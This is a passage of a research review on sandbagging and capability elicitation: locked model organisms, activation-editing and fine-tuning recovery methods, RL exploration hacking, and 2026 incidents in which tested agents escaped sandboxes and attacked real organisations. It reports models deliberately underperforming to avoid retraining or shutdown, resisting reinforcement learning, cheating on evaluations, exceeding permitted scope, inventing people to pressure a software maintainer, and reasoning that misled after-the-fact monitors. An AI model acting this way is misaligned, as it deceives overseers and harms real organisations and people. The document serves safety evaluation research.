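Training access corrected that mistake, because Cedar's scores rose sharply after a single demonstration. But honest models sometimes improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on the science test, so the team continued to suspect it. The reference model that the team knew to be honest gained 10 points on some reasoning tasks. Most models reached nearly perfect scores at tic-tac-toe after one demonstration, because the opponent always made the same moves, so a model could win by copying the game it had seen. The team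 also kept the training run's best result on each test, which favours lucky scores.

Some of the errors came from lack of time. The team never trained Yew, which had looked suspicious because it was less capable than they expected for its apparent size. Yew was actually a copy of the small reference model with extra layers that did nothing. The team also became less suspicious of Oak after training it on the wrong tasks. Taylor and colleagues think that with more time the team would probably have cleared Yew and exposed Oak, but that some false alarms would have been hard to avoid.

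Probes for deception pointed to Cedar in the first phase. But they also reacted to harmless habits in other models, such as overusing double negatives, so the team didn't trust them enough to act on the result.

A large improvement after training shows that a model can do more than it did before, but not why it had done less. For a capability evaluation this hardly matters, because the higher score is the relevant one whether the model was sandbagging or had misunderstood the format. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers routinely train models on the test tasks, without first trying to establish whether they sandbag. However, this teaches evaluators little about the model's propensities. A model that deliberately underperforms may be dangerous in ways that one confused by the instructions isn't, and training could remove the behaviour before anyone has understood it.

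### Editing activations

Fine-tuning takes some computing and may teach a model new things. Activation methods edit the model's activations and leave its weights unchanged. Steering usually adds a fixed vector to the activations, and this method failed in *The Elicitation Game*. Le, Tan and Williams-King dispute that conclusion in three papers published in 2026.

Their basic method, reference-grafting, finds a direction v as abliteration does, but from the difference between honest and sandbagging runs, and scales it to length 1. Any list of activations h has a coordinate h·v along this direction, and t is its average value in honest runs. While the locked model runs, the method replaces h with

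h + (t − h·v)·v.

This sets the coordinate to its honest value and leaves everything else as it was.

Simpler edits may fail because they don't move the coordinate far enough. In a locked version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the coordinate was about −28 when the model sandbagged and +68 when it was honest. As Le and colleagues moved it from the first value towards the second, accuracy stayed low until roughly +31, about 61 per cent of the way, and then rose steeply. Setting the coordinate to zero covers only 29 per cent of the distance, so the model stays below the threshold. Adding a fixed amount can also fall short.

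Grafting with edits at five layers recovered 94 to 101 per cent of the gap on all eleven models, which ranged from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. It also recovered 94 and 99 per cent on two of the locked Mistral models from *The Elicitation Game*, but only 44 per cent on a Gemma model from the same collection. This is strong evidence against the claim that steering can't recover answers to multiple-choice questions. For programming, grafting recovered at least 92 per cent on three models specialised in code. On a general model, it recovered only 39 per cent and damaged the model's normal programming.

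*A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026) explains why the choice of layer matters. In its account, early layers write a signal to sandbag, and a later layer reads that signal and forms the answer. An edit made before the model has finished writing the signal can be overwritten, and an edit made after the answer has formed comes too late. In one Llama model, the signal was written most strongly at layer 15 and the answer began to form around layer 22. A single edit worked at any layer from 11 to 19. Across 33 models without circuit breaking, one edit at a well-chosen layer recovered at least 70 per cent of the gap in 28. Some of the failures also fit the account. One Qwen model was still writing the signal after its answer had begun to form, and in that model one edit recovered 44 per cent of the gap, while edits across many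 layers recovered 95 per cent.

### Where the honest example comes from

Grafting needs examples of honest performance, which a sandbagging model withholds. Le and colleagues report that two to five pairs of honest and sandbagging runs are enough, but in most of their experiments they used the password to get the honest runs. When they didn't use the password at all, recovery fell to about 28 per cent.

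The honest examples can come from a harmless subject, which could spare evaluators from writing dangerous demonstrations. Le and colleagues used school science questions to find a direction that recovered about 90 per cent of the hidden performance on questions about hazardous knowledge. However, in the main transfer experiments the lock covered both subjects, as Cedar's sandbagging did, so they don't show that the method would work on a model like Oak. A direction from a model prompted to sandbag also recovered nothing in a model fine-tuned to sandbag. An evaluator would need honest examples from a model with the same kind of sandbagging as the one being tested, and might not know which kind that was.

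*Activation Flow* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026) uses an answer key instead of honest runs. The method takes a few questions with known answers, calculates one change to the activations that would make the model rank the right answer first on all of them, and uses that change in place of the difference between honest and sandbagging runs. With 40 labelled questions, average accuracy on new school science questions rose from 5 to 85 per cent across six locked models. Fine-tuning on the same questions gave 88 per cent, and the honest models scored 92 per cent.

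Forcing the model to fit the labelled questions exactly made the method worse. A version that did so scored 92 per cent on those questions but only 61 per cent on new ones. With a single labelled question, the model mostly learned which letter was correct for that question, and in one test it gave the same letter for 65 of 100 new questions. The better version ignores the finer adjustments, which probably suit only the questions in the sample.

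Niyigaba and colleagues, a separate team at Dartmouth College, study attention heads, the components that let a model combine information from different parts of a text. They measure how closely the activity of each pair of heads correlates in honest and sandbagging runs, then switch off the heads whose links to their usual group weaken most under sandbagging. This helped in all four models they told to underperform and lowered honest accuracy by at most 1.25 points. On the locked models in the earlier table, switching heads off added little to prompting. Training the selected heads on correct answers did much better than ordinary fine-tuning, but no better than worked examples.

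The models in the grafting studies were fairly easy to catch. The six in *Activation Flow* scored 5 per cent on average, well below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Models that reliably pick a wrong letter may also have a cleaner internal signal than models that perform like ordinary weaker ones. Grafting Cedar and Oak, which these studies did not include, would be an informative next experiment.

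### A lock that resists most methods

Grafting does not work on circuit-broken models. In one built by Le and colleagues, it recovered −11 per cent of the gap, meaning it made the answers slightly worse. Fine-tuning recovered at most 19 per cent. The model still had the ability, since it did well when given its password. Tan and colleagues likewise found that no edit at a single layer worked on any of their 15 circuit-broken models. They attribute this to many successive layers disturbing the activations, so that later layers undo any repair.

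Inserting the stored internal traces of the password into each layer did restore full performance. This is mathematically the same as typing the password into the prompt, so it helps only someone who has the password or something like it. A wrong password in the same format worked just as well, which suggests the models had learned to recognise a kind of text rather than one exact string.

The results for these models also depend on the scoring method. On a circuit-broken model from *The Elicitation Game*, grafting seemed to recover 89 per cent of the gap when Le and colleagues scored only the answer letter the model favoured. When they let the model write freely, much of the text was incoherent, and they put the real recovery at 35 per cent. The fairly high scores for fine-tuning and prompting on the circuit-broken base model in the earlier table may also need checking against free writing,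 because a correct letter doesn't show that the model could complete a task that takes pages of work.

### The methods compared

Fine-tuning is the best first choice for an evaluator who can train the model and has correct demonstrations of the test task. Prompting and an activation method can serve as checks that require few resources. The figures below come from different models and tests, so small differences between rows mean little.

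| Method | Access needed | Data needed | What it recovered | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting and worked examples | Sending prompts | None, or a few examples | 50 to 58% accuracy on two locked Mistral models | Programming; Cedar; lowered the score of Mistral-24B |
| Fine-tuning on the test task | Training the model | One demonstration for long answers, hundreds for multiple choice | Full performance in Cedar and Oak | Weak demonstrators; small samples of multiple-choice questions; one circuit-broken model |
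| Fine-tuning on other tasks | Training the model | Demonstrations of harmless tasks | 17 to 41 points on two of Cedar's tests | Oak |
| Reinforcement learning | Training the model | A way to score answers | Most of the ability at programming | Models that almost never succeed |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | Training the model | Mediocre demonstrations and imperfect scoring | 88 to 99% of full performance | Unreliable if either step is missing |
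| Anti-refusal training | Training the model | Compliant answers to harmful requests | Abilities hidden by refusals, as in gpt-oss | Cedar and Oak |
| Noise in the weights | The weights | Test questions and many runs | Doubled the accuracy of Qwen3-32B when a prompt told it to sandbag | At most 3% of the gap on eleven password-locked models |
| Reference-grafting | Activations | Two to five pairs of honest and sandbagging runs | 94 to 101% of the gap on eleven models | Circuit-broken models; sandbagging of a different origin |
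| Activation Flow | Activations and gradients | About 40 questions with answers | About 92% of the gap on average | One Mistral model reached 69%, against 88% with fine-tuning; no tests on long answers |
| Training selected attention heads | Activations and training | Honest and sandbagging runs, and correct answers | 52% accuracy on two locked Mistral models | 39% on a circuit-broken chat model |

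## When does a failed attempt to elicit show that the ability is absent?

An evaluator may try prompting, fine-tuning and activation methods on a model and still get a low score. Either the model can't do the task, or the methods failed to bring the ability out. Redwood Research has described in detail the grounds an evaluator would need to choose between these explanations.

### The argument for an upper bound

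Redwood lists reasons why a model might score below its ability: it might be sandbagging, have an aversion to harmful tasks that survived helpful-only training, or imitate a human approach even when a better one is available. An aversion to harm would probably appear across many tasks, so helpful-only training that includes some dangerous tasks should remove it. But sandbagging could be confined to the few tasks that matter most to a safety decision, and general compliance training might never affect it.

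The developer therefore has to show either that sandbagging is unlikely in this model, or that fine-tuning on the dangerous task would have removed it. Fine-tuning removes it only if

- the training includes situations in which the model would sandbag,
- full effort earns a better score in training than underperformance does, and
- the training actually changes the behaviour that it penalises.

A developer who was 90 per cent sure of each of the three conditions would be only 73 per cent sure of all three, if they were independent. But if the developer also put the chance of sandbagging at 10 per cent, the chance that the model was sandbagging and training had missed it would be about 3 per cent, so two moderately good arguments can together make a strong one. The 3 per cent figure assumes that sandbagging and a failure of training are independent, but a model capable enough to sandbag well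 may also be better at resisting training.

### Whether a model would sandbag

Redwood suggests three kinds of evidence against sandbagging: the model can't work out how to sandbag, its scores continue the trend of earlier models, and it does better on easy problems than on hard ones. Sandbagging on only a few tasks may also leave a suspicious gap in scores, while ordinary training is likely to correct sandbagging on many tasks. This evidence is weakest for unusual abilities, such as fooling a probe, because nobody knows what score to expect.

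When Redwood made this argument, it judged that language models could barely reason about deceiving an evaluator. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found that later models could do so. The researchers gave models questions about dangerous biology, along with varying amounts of information about a simulated training run in which high scores would lead to shutdown or retraining. When the prompt also supplied a strategy for underperforming, Gemini 3.0 Pro's accuracy fell by up to 58 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by about 45.

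When the prompt mentioned only the training, the models mostly answered honestly, refused, or knowingly gave wrong answers to avoid revealing harmful information. The deliberate wrong answers are a serious problem for evaluators, who can't detect them by counting refusals. A model may sandbag on a dangerous test out of the same concern about harm that makes it refuse, without plotting anything.

In another experiment, twelve models had access to files containing information about their training. They underperformed to avoid being retrained in 23.3 per cent of runs when the files held the most information and 17.9 per cent when they held the least. With 240 runs per condition, that difference could easily be chance. Jang and colleagues conclude that frontier models don't underperform like this spontaneously. These figures are compatible with that conclusion because the files gave the models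 a motive. But an evaluator might accidentally supply the same motive by giving an agent access to notes about a test.

A developer can therefore no longer argue that a model is unable to sandbag. The developer has to show that the model is not inclined to, which is harder, and the version that evaluators use to measure capability may have different inclinations. Helpful-only Claude Opus 4.5, for example, sandbagged much more than the ordinary version.

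### Whether the training reaches the right tasks

If training and test tasks are drawn at random from the same large pool, a model that sandbags on the test will probably also sandbag somewhere in training. But evaluators of dangerous abilities seldom have a large pool. In Redwood's example, a developer trains a model on five of its ten tasks and tests it on the other five. One of the ten is collusion, in which a model secretly cooperates with another model that is supposed to monitor it.

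If the model sandbags only on collusion, there is a 50 per cent chance that this task falls in the test half, which is not used for training. If it sandbags on two of the ten tasks, the chance that both fall in the test half is 22 per cent, and for three tasks it is 8 per cent. Sandbagging is therefore hardest to train away when it is most selective, as it was in Oak, the model in the auditing game that underperformed only on hacking.

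The evaluator could write several collusion problems and put some in each half, but this risks teaching the model to collude. According to Redwood, even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, could probably learn to misbehave whenever a prompt contained the date 2024. If the evaluated model succeeded after training on collusion problems, that would therefore be little evidence of what it could do before.

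Training on demonstrations may also fail if the model can tell its own text from text that someone else wrote. It could then learn to continue a human expert's solution well but still perform badly whenever it has to write the whole answer. Redwood suggests mixing human-written and model-written passages irregularly, so that the model can't tell which kind comes next. Experiments so far show little sign of this problem. When researchers took models built to sandbag and trained them on good demonstrations, the models also did better on answers they wrote from the beginning.

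### What demonstrations can establish

Under favourable conditions, training on demonstrations can support an upper bound. Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* describes what such training guarantees:

ability brought out ≥ the lower of D and M,

where D is the level of the demonstrations and M is the level the model can reach by imitating them. Suppose an evaluator trains a model on the games of chess grandmasters. If it still plays worse than a grandmaster, it probably couldn't play at that level before the training either. If it now plays as well as a grandmaster, it may have been better than one all along, and the demonstrations can't show how much better.

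So a model's failure to reach the demonstrators' level is good evidence only that it can't do the task their way. A model that is bad at copying people may still do the task well using its own approach. Redwood cites a research engineering benchmark on which AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did. Training the agents to imitate the experts would remove that habit. Taylor and colleagues likewise warn that demonstrations from another model could disrupt the style of reasoning a model has developed for itself.

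Training may also do little to correct rare deliberate failures, because they barely affect the average score. If a model deliberately fails one task in 1,000, its average score falls by at most a tenth of a percentage point. But that task could still decide the evaluation if a single success would be dangerous.

This kind of training may not be able to elicit some abilities at all. Redwood imagines a model that can learn from experience over a month of continuous work. It might have acquired that ability by generalizing from shorter tasks, and developers might have no practical way to train it on month-long examples.

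Stress tests can't show whether an ability is absent if nobody has yet seen that ability at full strength, because nobody can build a locked model that has it. Greenblatt and colleagues could score their elicitation methods because the password gave them the full ability to compare with. The difficulty of unlocking a model can also depend on when it learned the lock. In a small artificial task, models that had learned the lock during their original training needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as models that had learned it in later fine-tuning, though all of them did unlock.

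### Why reinforcement learning needs the model to try

Reinforcement learning avoids the limit set by human demonstrators, because the model learns from its own best attempts. It therefore depends on the model to produce some good ones. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt each task several times and compares the scores within the group. Attempt i gets the weight

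(rᵢ − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group,

where rᵢ is its own score. Training makes attempts with positive weights more likely and those with negative weights less likely. If one of eight attempts succeeds, it gets a weight of about 2.6 and each failure gets −0.4. If all eight fail, every score equals the average, all the weights are zero, and the model learns nothing about the task.

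With a success rate of p, the chance that all eight attempts fail is (1 − p)⁸. For p = 0.001 this is 0.999⁸, or about 99.2 per cent.

| Success rate per attempt | Groups of 8 with no success | Groups with a success, per 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 43.0% | 570 |
| 0.01 | 92.3% | 77 |
| 0.001 | 99.2% | 8 |
| 0.000001 | 99.9992% | 0.008 |

Training can still improve a model that makes honest attempts and has a success rate of 0.001. Eight of every 1,000 groups of attempts contain a success, and each success that training reinforces makes the next one more likely. A model that fails on purpose to avoid improving has to fail far more consistently. In a training run of 256,000 attempts, a success rate of 0.001 would give about 256 successes to reinforce. To have a good chance of producing none, the model would need a success rate of around one in a million.

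A reinforcement learning run in which every attempt scores zero is uninformative because the scores don't vary. Control engineering has a similar problem. Data that lack persistency of excitation, meaning that the input doesn't vary enough, leave some of a system's properties undetermined however long the record is. The analogy is limited, because the engineer can calculate which properties are undetermined and can add a signal to the input. In reinforcement learning, the system under test generates the data itself, and no equation shows how much is missing.

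Evaluators can at least measure how much signal a training run had. If a model's score stayed flat and the scores within almost every group of attempts were equal, the run is hardly evidence of inability. If the score stayed flat even though many groups contained both successes and failures, the model may be near its limit, because training had successes to reinforce and still didn't help.

### Models built to resist

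Exploration hacking is the deliberate version of this failure. Redwood Research's *Notes on countermeasures for exploration hacking (aka sandbagging)* defines it as a model intentionally giving very low probability to actions that would perform well, so that training never samples and reinforces them. A model could do this most easily with something it already knows. For example, if it had learned of an unreported operating system flaw during its original training, it could hide the flaw by never mentioning it. A model that didn't know which approach would work would be much more likely to try it by accident. This is a problem for capability evaluations, which are meant to find what a model already knows.

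Jang and colleagues tested whether such resistance is possible. They trained models with 14 billion parameters to underperform on biology or programming tasks, then used reinforcement learning to try to restore the ability. Some of the models resisted. One stayed well below its real level for more than 500 training steps, while a model that was only instructed to underperform recovered within 100. Others underperformed only when there were signs of a safety test. During the reinforcement learning, one of these got better at biology questions without such signs and worse at questions with them, although the training rewarded correct answers in both cases.

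The same kind of training had largely succeeded on password-locked models if they sometimes produced good answers. The two results show that a failure of reinforcement learning is weaker evidence of inability than it once seemed, but they don't show that current models resist in this way. Jang and colleagues deliberately trained their models to resist, used a single model family and a single training algorithm, and say that stronger training might have overcome the resistance. Training did overcome it in models where it was weaker. *Resisting RL Elicitation of Biosecurity Capabilities*, an earlier report on this research, adds that the models' written reasoning openly described their intention to underperform.

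Several countermeasures worked. An AI monitor could distinguish the resistant models from models that were actually less able, even when it saw only the finished work. Adding random noise to the weights raised scores on the hidden tasks at first, before damaging the model, though it had little effect on the locked models in other studies. Detailed scoring also made resistance harder, because if a program gets credit for each test case it passes, eight failed programs will usually have different scores, and training can build on the best of them.

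Training on good examples was the most effective remedy, and it doesn't depend on what the model tries. On the biology questions, ten steps of this training raised accuracy from 80 to 98 per cent in the situations where the model had been underperforming. On programming, examples from a much smaller model restored the hidden ability within about 100 steps. An evaluator who can supply decent examples should therefore use them before reinforcement learning. Where nobody can supply any, Redwood proposes that people suggest promising strategies and check that the model carries them out. Alternatively, several models could explore the same task, so that one model's success can serve as an example for the others.

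### Revealing an ability or teaching it

Heavy training creates the opposite risk, that the evaluator teaches the model something it couldn't do and then reports it as a hidden ability. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, draw the line at what a model could already produce within a practical budget of attempts and computing. Training that makes such behaviour more frequent is elicitation, and training that puts new behaviour within reach is creation. The size of the improvement doesn't settle which has happened. In an idealised form of reinforcement learning, the trained model gives an answer y with a probability proportional to

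p₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β),

where p₀ is its probability before training, R is the reward, and β sets how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour. Suppose right answers earn 1, wrong answers earn 0, and β is 0.1. The formula then multiplies the odds of a right answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A success rate of 0.1 per cent becomes 96 per cent. This looks like a new ability, but the model had it already and used it once in 1,000 attempts. An evaluator can check by sampling: 1,000 attempts at a task before the training would have had a 63 per cent chance of including a success. (The check doesn't work for multiple-choice tests, where a lucky guess counts as a success.)

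The number of examples a model needs is another clue. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure how much useful information a model absorbs from its training examples:

EDL = (sum of the model's losses on n examples, each measured before it learns from that example) − n × (its final loss on new examples).

The loss measures surprise in bits, so a blind guess among four answers has a loss of 2 bits. Suppose two models both start at 2 bits and end at 0.1 after 1,000 examples. One drops to 0.1 right after the first example, so its losses add up to 101.9 bits, and subtracting 1,000 × 0.1 leaves an EDL of 1.9 bits. The other improves at a steady rate throughout, so its losses add up to about 1,050 bits and its EDL is about 950. Their scores before and after are identical, but the first model absorbed so little from the examples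 that it must already have had most of what it needed.

A single example can be enough to elicit an ability the model already has, because it may only need to show the model which kind of response is wanted. A model asked "What is 2 + 2?" might give the number or describe the question as simple addition, and one sample answer shows which to do. Teaching a model a body of new facts usually takes more examples, because each fact has to appear in the training data. If each example contains one of 100 facts, chosen at random, it takes about 519 examples on average to cover them all.

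Experiments support this picture. *Bits That Count* applies the measure to several model families and types of task, and finds that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to a comparable level. Controlled experiments link the difference to what a model knew beforehand. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half the gap between a pretrained model and the same model after full fine-tuning. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold at most 200 bytes, far too little for the contents of a biology textbook. Such evidence isn't always conclusive, though, because a model might also learn a simple new rule from one example.

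Evaluators need to test on problems that they didn't use for training. Greenblatt and colleagues set aside 30 per cent of their problems for elicitation and another 20 per cent for the final test, so a model couldn't score well by memorising answers. Improvement on new problems after four demonstrations suggests that the model already had the ability, but after 50,000 demonstrations, the training could have created it.

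A control model known to be honest shows how much the same training improves a model that is hiding nothing. In the auditing game, the honest reference model gained 10 points on reasoning tasks, and it gained just as much when the blue team trained it only on a programming example. A gain of that size therefore isn't evidence of sandbagging, even when it carries over from one subject to another. If training brings out the ability in a second control model, one known to have it, but not in the model under test, the failure isn't due to a badly designed training run.

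Sometimes the evaluator doesn't need to know whether training revealed an ability or taught it. If anyone can download a model's weights, an attacker can run the same training, so the higher score is the relevant one either way. The distinction then affects only the resources an attacker needs. Donoway and colleagues point out that people with few resources may be able to unlock a latent ability, while teaching a missing one takes more data and computing. But if users can reach a model only through a company's service and can't fine-tune it, an ability that the evaluator taught adds nothing to what they could get from the model. Nor does it add to what the original model could do by itself, unless the model could learn the ability while working.

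### Safety margins

A company doesn't have to measure a model's ability exactly if the result is far enough below the level that would worry it. Suppose the level is a score of 50 per cent, and that elicitation raises a model's score from 20 to 30 per cent. If the method recovers a share ρ of whatever is hidden, the model's real ability is

20 + (30 − 20)/ρ.

The real ability is 31 per cent with ρ = 0.9 and 53 per cent with ρ = 0.3, so the margin of 20 points is sufficient as long as the method recovers more than a third of the hidden ability. Fine-tuning on good demonstrations recovered much more than a third on most locked models. On one circuit-broken model, however, it recovered at most 19 per cent, which would put the real ability here at 73 per cent or more.

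The formula is least useful when elicitation doesn't change the score at all. The model may have no hidden ability, or ρ may be zero, in which case the hidden ability could be any size. To rule out a ρ of zero, the evaluator needs evidence that the method works on models like this one, but all the available recovery rates come from models that researchers locked on purpose.

Barnett and Thiergart note that the first versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's safety frameworks also explicitly included a "safety buffer". The company tests for milder abilities that should appear first, and repeats the tests often enough to detect them before the dangerous ones emerge. Barnett and Thiergart object that the gap may be smaller than expected, or that both kinds of ability may appear together, for instance because one improvement in elicitation unlocks both.

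### How long a result lasts

A negative result holds only for a particular model with the tools and methods of the time. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) note in *The Elicitation Game* that people have brought out latent abilities in models "sometimes long after initial release". Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a 2024 test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 per cent of a set of buffer overflows, a common type of memory error in software. With better scaffolding from a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71 per cent on the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly, a larger gain than most companies would have allowed for in their safety margins.

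Redwood proposes treating each result as valid only for fixed conditions and repeating the evaluation whenever scaffolding or training methods improve. If new tools added 4 points to a model's score every three months, a margin of 20 points would last 15 months, and the company would have to test again well before then. Retesting works only while the company controls the model and can restrict it after a bad result. Once the weights are public or stolen, the company can't undo a mistake that a later test reveals. The margin for an open-weight model therefore has to cover every improvement people are likely to make for as long as they use it.

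### Whether elicitation is good enough

Those who trust elicitation can argue that sandbagging is probably easy to train away. Redwood compares it to refusal, which takes very few examples to remove, and argues that the cause of the underperformance shouldn't matter much as long as dropping it improves the score. The experiments mostly support this. Prompted, password-locked and exploration-hacking models underperformed for different reasons, and good demonstrations restored most of them. The results on information also suggest that if latent abilities usually take a handful of examples to bring out, a model that still fails after thousands of good ones probably doesn't have the ability. Circuit-broken models are the main exception, but someone made them that way on purpose, and a developer would normally know whether its own model had been through such training.

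For misuse, evaluators only have to be better at eliciting the ability than the likely attackers. Redwood imagines a red team of 100 full-time contractors, who would probably outnumber lone terrorists and be more skilled on average. When someone publishes a better way to use the model, the red team can adopt it too.

Barnett and Thiergart doubt that current evaluations meet this standard, and a hostile state might have better experts than the red team. Their stronger objection is about systems that act on their own and surpass their evaluators. If a model had discovered a kind of security flaw unknown to people, nobody could write demonstrations of how to exploit it. Evaluators could still use reinforcement learning, but a model can defeat that method by not trying. They could also test whether the model can resist training, but Redwood concedes that the model might sandbag on that test too.

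## What does it cost to test with the safeguards off, and who may do it?

An attacker who uses a model to break into a company's network will try to get round the model's filters, and will have internet access and plenty of free hacking tools. An evaluator who leaves the filters on and the internet off may therefore underestimate what the attacker could achieve. For this reason, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) routinely tested models' hacking ability with the developers' filters disabled and the internet available. AISI's *Incident Report* describes this as common practice in the field. It also acknowledges that AISI had accepted the risk of testing this way with earlier models and was too slow to reconsider it as models improved.

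Between 21 July and 4 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that models under test had attacked real organisations or people.

### The incidents of 2026

In the first disclosure, OpenAI reported that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, quotes OpenAI's statement that its safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" during the test. The agents were trying to cheat on the evaluation, and OpenAI's monitoring did not flag their actions. They also entered a second company's systems. In September OpenAI disclosed another escape and paused training for the second time in three months.

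Anthropic responded to the first disclosure by searching its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in 141,006 test runs, in which Claude models broke into the live systems of three organisations. The models were working on capture-the-flag challenges, with prompts that described their environment as a simulation without internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that built the test environment. The models ran without the filters and monitoring of the public versions but kept their safety training, so they weren't helpful-only models. In the worst case, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had noticed the intrusion.

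In August Anthropic found a fourth incident among transcripts that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

Security staff at AISI noticed unusual data leaving a test machine on 28 July. The institute had run one hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real targets, 17 of them by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier and nobody had been monitoring the tests as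 they ran.

### What the rates measure

AISI's 10 runs in 122 are about 8 per cent. Anthropic's three incidents took place in six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. The two rates differ by a factor of nearly 2,000, but this doesn't mean that AISI's models were 2,000 times as badly behaved. Let o be the share of runs in which a model has an open route to real systems, and h the chance that it attacks one when it has such a route. Then

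observed rate = o × h.

The connection was always open at AISI, so o was 1 and the 8 per cent estimates h for that challenge and mix of models. Anthropic keeps most of its hacking tests offline, so o was probably very small there and its low rate is weak evidence about h.

Anthropic later measured h more directly by building a simulated task whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. It reports that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of attempts, and that the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so roughly 30 per cent of the time. If h is 80 per cent and one run in 10,000 has an open connection, 141,006 runs will produce about 11 attacks, so a model with a strong tendency to attack can still produce a very low count. The simulation also has a weakness, because the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was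 simulated.

AISI's figures also vary by model. Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs (21 per cent), GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, and the other five models in none of 44. These runs weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. The 21 per cent is therefore probably a poor guide to how often a single Mythos 5 agent would start such an attack on its own.

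### Four causes

The three organisations had all removed the filters, but their networks and tasks differed.

| Organisation | Filters | Network | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Off | Sealed, but the models broke out | An internal evaluation on which the agents tried to cheat |
| Anthropic | Off | Open by mistake | The prompt ruled out internet access and set no limits on where to search |
| AISI | Off | Open on purpose | Some prompts wrongly implied that no permitted solution existed |

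Anthropic later found that the filters on the public Claude Fable 5 would have blocked its three main incidents. But evaluators had deliberately removed the filters, and the real failure was that nothing else adequately contained the models.

Anthropic judged that a properly sealed network would have prevented its incidents, but OpenAI's models found a way through one. Evaluators can rely less on isolation alone as models become more capable, and they run these tests because nobody yet knows how capable the model is.

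Badly specified tasks led the models to look beyond their intended targets. In some of Anthropic's runs, the model couldn't reach its fictional target and looked for alternatives. One fictional company also shared its name with a real website. AISI suspects that models are more likely to break rules when a task is nearly impossible. But its agents sometimes misbehaved even when their instructions were sufficient to solve the challenge as intended, so faulty prompts can't be the whole explanation.

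Anthropic changed its mind about how much to blame the models. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. In September it wrote that it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about the models' beliefs from what they said. It had rerun the models from chosen points in the transcripts with the evidence edited. When the signs of a real network became clearer, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of harm but mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown single pieces of the evidence without the preceding context, were much more likely to conclude that the system was real.

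Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. A third model, used only for internal research, stopped by itself once it realised that its target was real. But it continued in most of the reruns, so it may have stopped in the original run only by luck. Anthropic concludes that the models reasoned in a biased way about their surroundings and pursued the task recklessly.

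This is unusually good evidence of propensity, because the models had their original weights and safety training and the targets were real. Anthropic's planned tests before release had given no sign of anything so severe. None of them included a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real.

### What each reform gives up

Anthropic and AISI both paused some cyber tests while they made changes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own tests. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most of its work around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Two months without such tests is a real loss because a new model can make the latest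 results outdated within a few months.

Some of the reforms sacrifice almost no evidence, because they don't change the problem that the model has to solve. Anthropic now asks outside testers to check before every evaluation that the network is sealed, and to keep the keys to the model's programming interface outside the test environment. Australian government guidance published in November, *Securing AI testing environments*, recommends short-lived credentials and rehearsals of emergency shutdown. It covers tests that reduce or disable a model's safeguards, among others, and warns against relying on prompts or the model's own safeguards to manage the risk.

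**Isolation.** Anthropic's rules make testing without internet access the default, and AISI now requires evaluators to justify a connection. Without one, evaluators learn less about what the model could do with online tools, and nothing about whether it would misuse a real connection. Preinstalling common tools in the test environment helps, but only with the tools that someone anticipated. AISI is building finer controls that should permit some traffic and block the rest, which would be more realistic than cutting off access completely. The model may also infer from a sealed environment that it is being tested. AISI reports in a summary that, in an experiment earlier in 2026, an agent in one of its isolated environments worked out the institute's name and the identity of a human operator, despite countermeasures.

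A live monitor that ends a run at the first forbidden action prevents harm, but the evaluator never sees what the model would have done next. Stopped runs leave the same gap in the data as refusals do. The evaluator also loses evidence about the model's conduct. A monitor would have stopped Anthropic's research model before it could stop itself, and the company would have recorded only the forbidden action.

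The evaluator also has to choose what the monitor reads. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in its incidents. A separate set, which reviewed the model's written reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because that reasoning led them to conclude that nothing was real. Monitors that read actions and network traffic are harder to mislead in this way.

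Anthropic now wants every prompt to state which targets and actions are permitted, and to phrase the limits as instructions. If someone leaves a connection open by mistake, "You should not access the internet" still applies, but "You do not have internet access" becomes false and may lead the model to treat real systems as simulated. A test with stated limits no longer shows what a model does when nobody has mentioned a limit, which must be common in ordinary use. Limits can also rule out methods an attacker would use, such as deceiving an employee. But crossing a line is much clearer evidence of misconduct when the model was plainly told not to.

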